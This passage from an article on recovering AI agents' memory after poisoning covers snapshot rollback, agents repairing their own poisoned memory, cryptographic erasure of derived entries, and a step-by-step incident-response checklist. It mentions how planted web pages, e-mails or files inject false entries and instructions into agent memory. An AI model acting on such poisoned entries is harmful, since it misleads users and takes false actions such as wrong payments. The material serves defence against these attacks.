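If nobody can find every copy, the operator can roll the whole memory back to its state before the attack. Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in the systems they surveyed. Research on agent memory has paid more attention to storing and retrieving information than to recovering from errors.

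*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) adds rollback to Google's open-source toolkit for agents. After each write, the software saves a snapshot of the entire memory and a short description of what changed. A rollback restores an old snapshot and discards all later ones. Google's commercial Vertex AI service also keeps past versions, but separately for each memory.

When a user asks ChronoMem in ordinary words to undo something, the software searches the descriptions by keyword and by meaning, combines the two rankings and has another model reorder the best candidates. It put the right version first in 20.5 per cent of requests on one set of long conversations and 33.4 per cent on another (the paper's text gives 39.4). Restoring a version that is one write too late leaves the poison in place, and restoring one that is much too early discards legitimate memories. An operator who knows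 from the record of origin when the poison arrived can skip the search and give the version number.

Restoring an earlier version of the memory works much better than telling the model to ignore what was added later. When Su and colleagues only told models to answer as if later information didn't exist, the answers on the first set of conversations scored 0.9 to 2.8 per cent for overlap with the correct ones. After a ChronoMem rollback, the scores were 31.3 to 38.5 per cent. The study used three small, older models and no poisoned memories, so the comparison supports rollback in principle but doesn't measure recovery from an attack.

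Rollback has a high price when the attack is old. If a page planted an entry in March and the user notices in June, the March snapshot lacks three months of honest memories. It may also contain things she has deleted since, such as a note about her health. Lin and colleagues therefore require a restored memory to respect current decisions:

$$L(\text{rollback}(M_t, t_0)) = P_t(L(M_{t_0}))$$

$L$ is the part of the memory that the assistant can use, $M_{t_0}$ is the memory at the earlier time, and $P_t$ applies every deletion and access rule in force today. Because $P_t$ applies today's access rules, a former colleague doesn't regain access when an administrator restores a team's memory.

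### Removing only the poison

Selective repair is meant to remove the poison and keep everything else. Chen and colleagues tested it in 310 invented cases from office work, programming and daily life. In each case, an ordinary task poisoned an agent's memory. The agent then received a general request to clean up a separate copy of that memory, without being told which entry was planted. A repair counted as successful if the poison was gone and every legitimate memory on a list was still there.

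Averaged over 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model, the agents removed the poison in 86.3 per cent of the poisoned cases. They kept all the required honest memories in 62.5 per cent, and managed both in 56.1 per cent. Losing honest memories was therefore a more common failure than leaving the poison behind. Success also depended heavily on the combination. The table gives the range over three models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.5), in per cent:

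| Memory system | Repaired in OpenClaw | Repaired in Hermes |
|---|---:|---:|
| The agent's own files | 46.3–87.5 | 37.1–51.2 |
| Mem0 | 35.1–86.0 | 31.8–62.0 |
| Mem0 with a graph | 38.8–86.7 | 32.2–55.2 |
| A-MEM | 87.6–93.3 | 21.2–48.9 |

A-MEM had both the best and the worst results, so repair that works well with one agent may work poorly with another. A model judged the outcomes, agreeing with human annotators on about 91 per cent of labels, and each case ran only once per combination, so small differences in the table mean little. But the gap between A-MEM's two columns is far too large for judging errors to explain.

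Asking the agent to clean its own memory is convenient, but the agent may well delete legitimate entries too. It makes sense to copy the store first and compare the two versions afterwards.

### Deleting everything derived from a source

A system with complete records of origin can find the derived entries without asking a model to recognise them. Ameur and colleagues built such a system, LinEra, for people who want their personal data erased. It encrypts each memory with a key that depends on the keys of the memories it came from:

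$$k_d = H\big(k_{p_1}, \dots, k_{p_m}, F(S, t_d)\big)$$

Here $k_d$ is the key of a derived entry, $k_{p_1}$ to $k_{p_m}$ are its parents' keys, and $H$ is a one-way function. $F(S, t_d)$ is a value that the software calculates from a master secret $S$ and the entry's label $t_d$. The keys of original messages also come from $S$. To forget a message, LinEra alters $S$ so that it can never again produce that message's key. Every entry derived from the message, including copies in backups, then becomes unreadable without the software having to locate it.

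LinEra counts everything in the model's context as a parent of the new entry, because any of it could have influenced that entry. Under this rule, an attacker who stole all the files and the current keys recovered none of the 71 planted secrets, compared with 70 after ordinary deletion. A looser version, which counted only the three most similar items as parents, still revealed the subject of 13 secrets.

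The strict rule erases many honest memories too. If an entry depends on $f$ earlier messages, or turns, and the user forgets a random share $p$ of all turns, the entry survives with probability of about $(1-p)^f$. When $p$ is 1 per cent, an entry based on 4 turns survives 96 per cent of the time and one based on 180 turns only 16 per cent. Ameur and colleagues compared a model that summarised whole sessions, with earlier summaries in view, and one that extracted facts from four turns at a time:

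| Result of forgetting 1% of turns | Whole-session summaries | Four-turn windows |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average number of turns behind an entry | 181.5 | 3.8 |
| Derived memories erased (%) | 73.0 | 3.8 |
| Answer score before forgetting (%) | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Answer score afterwards (%) | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| Answer score after rewriting lost memories (%) | 27.9 | 31.8 |

The answer score measures overlap with the correct answers. Short windows gave better answers even before any forgetting, at least with models this small. Rewriting the lost memories from the surviving messages restored the scores in both designs, and took 19 minutes for the whole-session summaries. Developers who want to be able to clean a memory later therefore have good reason to keep the memory writer's context short. Mem0 gives its writer the last ten messages. In a 60-message test with LinEra attached, forgetting the sensitive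 messages removed all but 3 of 130 memories.

Ameur and colleagues didn't test LinEra on poisoned memories. It should work well against an attack through one web page, because deleting that page would also make every summary based on it unreadable. But if the attacker sent the same claim in three e-mails, the operator would have to find and delete all three. LinEra can also lose track of poison that passes through the agent's own work. If the agent writes a false account number into a spreadsheet and reads the file a week later, LinEra stores the contents as a new source with no links to earlier entries.

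### What to do after a suspected poisoning

No form of deletion reverses what the agent has already done. Su and colleagues exclude effects on outside services from ChronoMem's rollback, and Ding and colleagues argue that such commitments must stay traceable to the memory that authorised them. An operator can cancel a booking or ask a bank to recall a payment, but can't make a stranger forget a leaked document. The evidence on attacks and repair suggests the following order of work:

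1. **Stop the agent from acting and writing.** Turn off memory, close open sessions, and pause scheduled tasks and background consolidation. Scheduled tasks are especially urgent, because they can run when no user is there to object.
2. **Copy the store and its logs before changing anything.** Automatic expiry should stop too, or it may delete the evidence. The copy needs restricted access, because it contains both the poison and the user's private information.
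3. **Deal with urgent damage outside the memory.** Change exposed passwords, call the bank and warn people who received false or private information. This can't wait for a complete investigation, since a payment may become harder to recover with each hour.
4. **Trace the poison in both directions.** Work back from the suspicious entry to the page, message or user it came from, then forward to everything derived from that source and every action that relied on it. Include instruction files, scheduled tasks, saved skills, and the memories of other people who share the store or its files.
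5. **Block the source, then clean the memory.** If the records of origin are complete, delete the source and its descendants. If they aren't, restore a snapshot from before the first poisoned write and add back later entries after checking them. Selective repair by the agent itself is the least predictable choice.
6. **Rebuild what depends on the store.** This covers search indexes, summaries and cached answers. Apply the user's earlier deletions and current access rules again before anyone uses the restored memory.
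7. **Test in fresh sessions, with actions disabled.** The requests should concern the subject of the poison, because planted entries rarely show themselves elsewhere. One clean answer proves little, since some planted instructions in Li and colleagues' tests failed in one session and worked in the next. It is therefore worth searching the store directly as well, and repeating the search after the assistant has been back in use for a few weeks.
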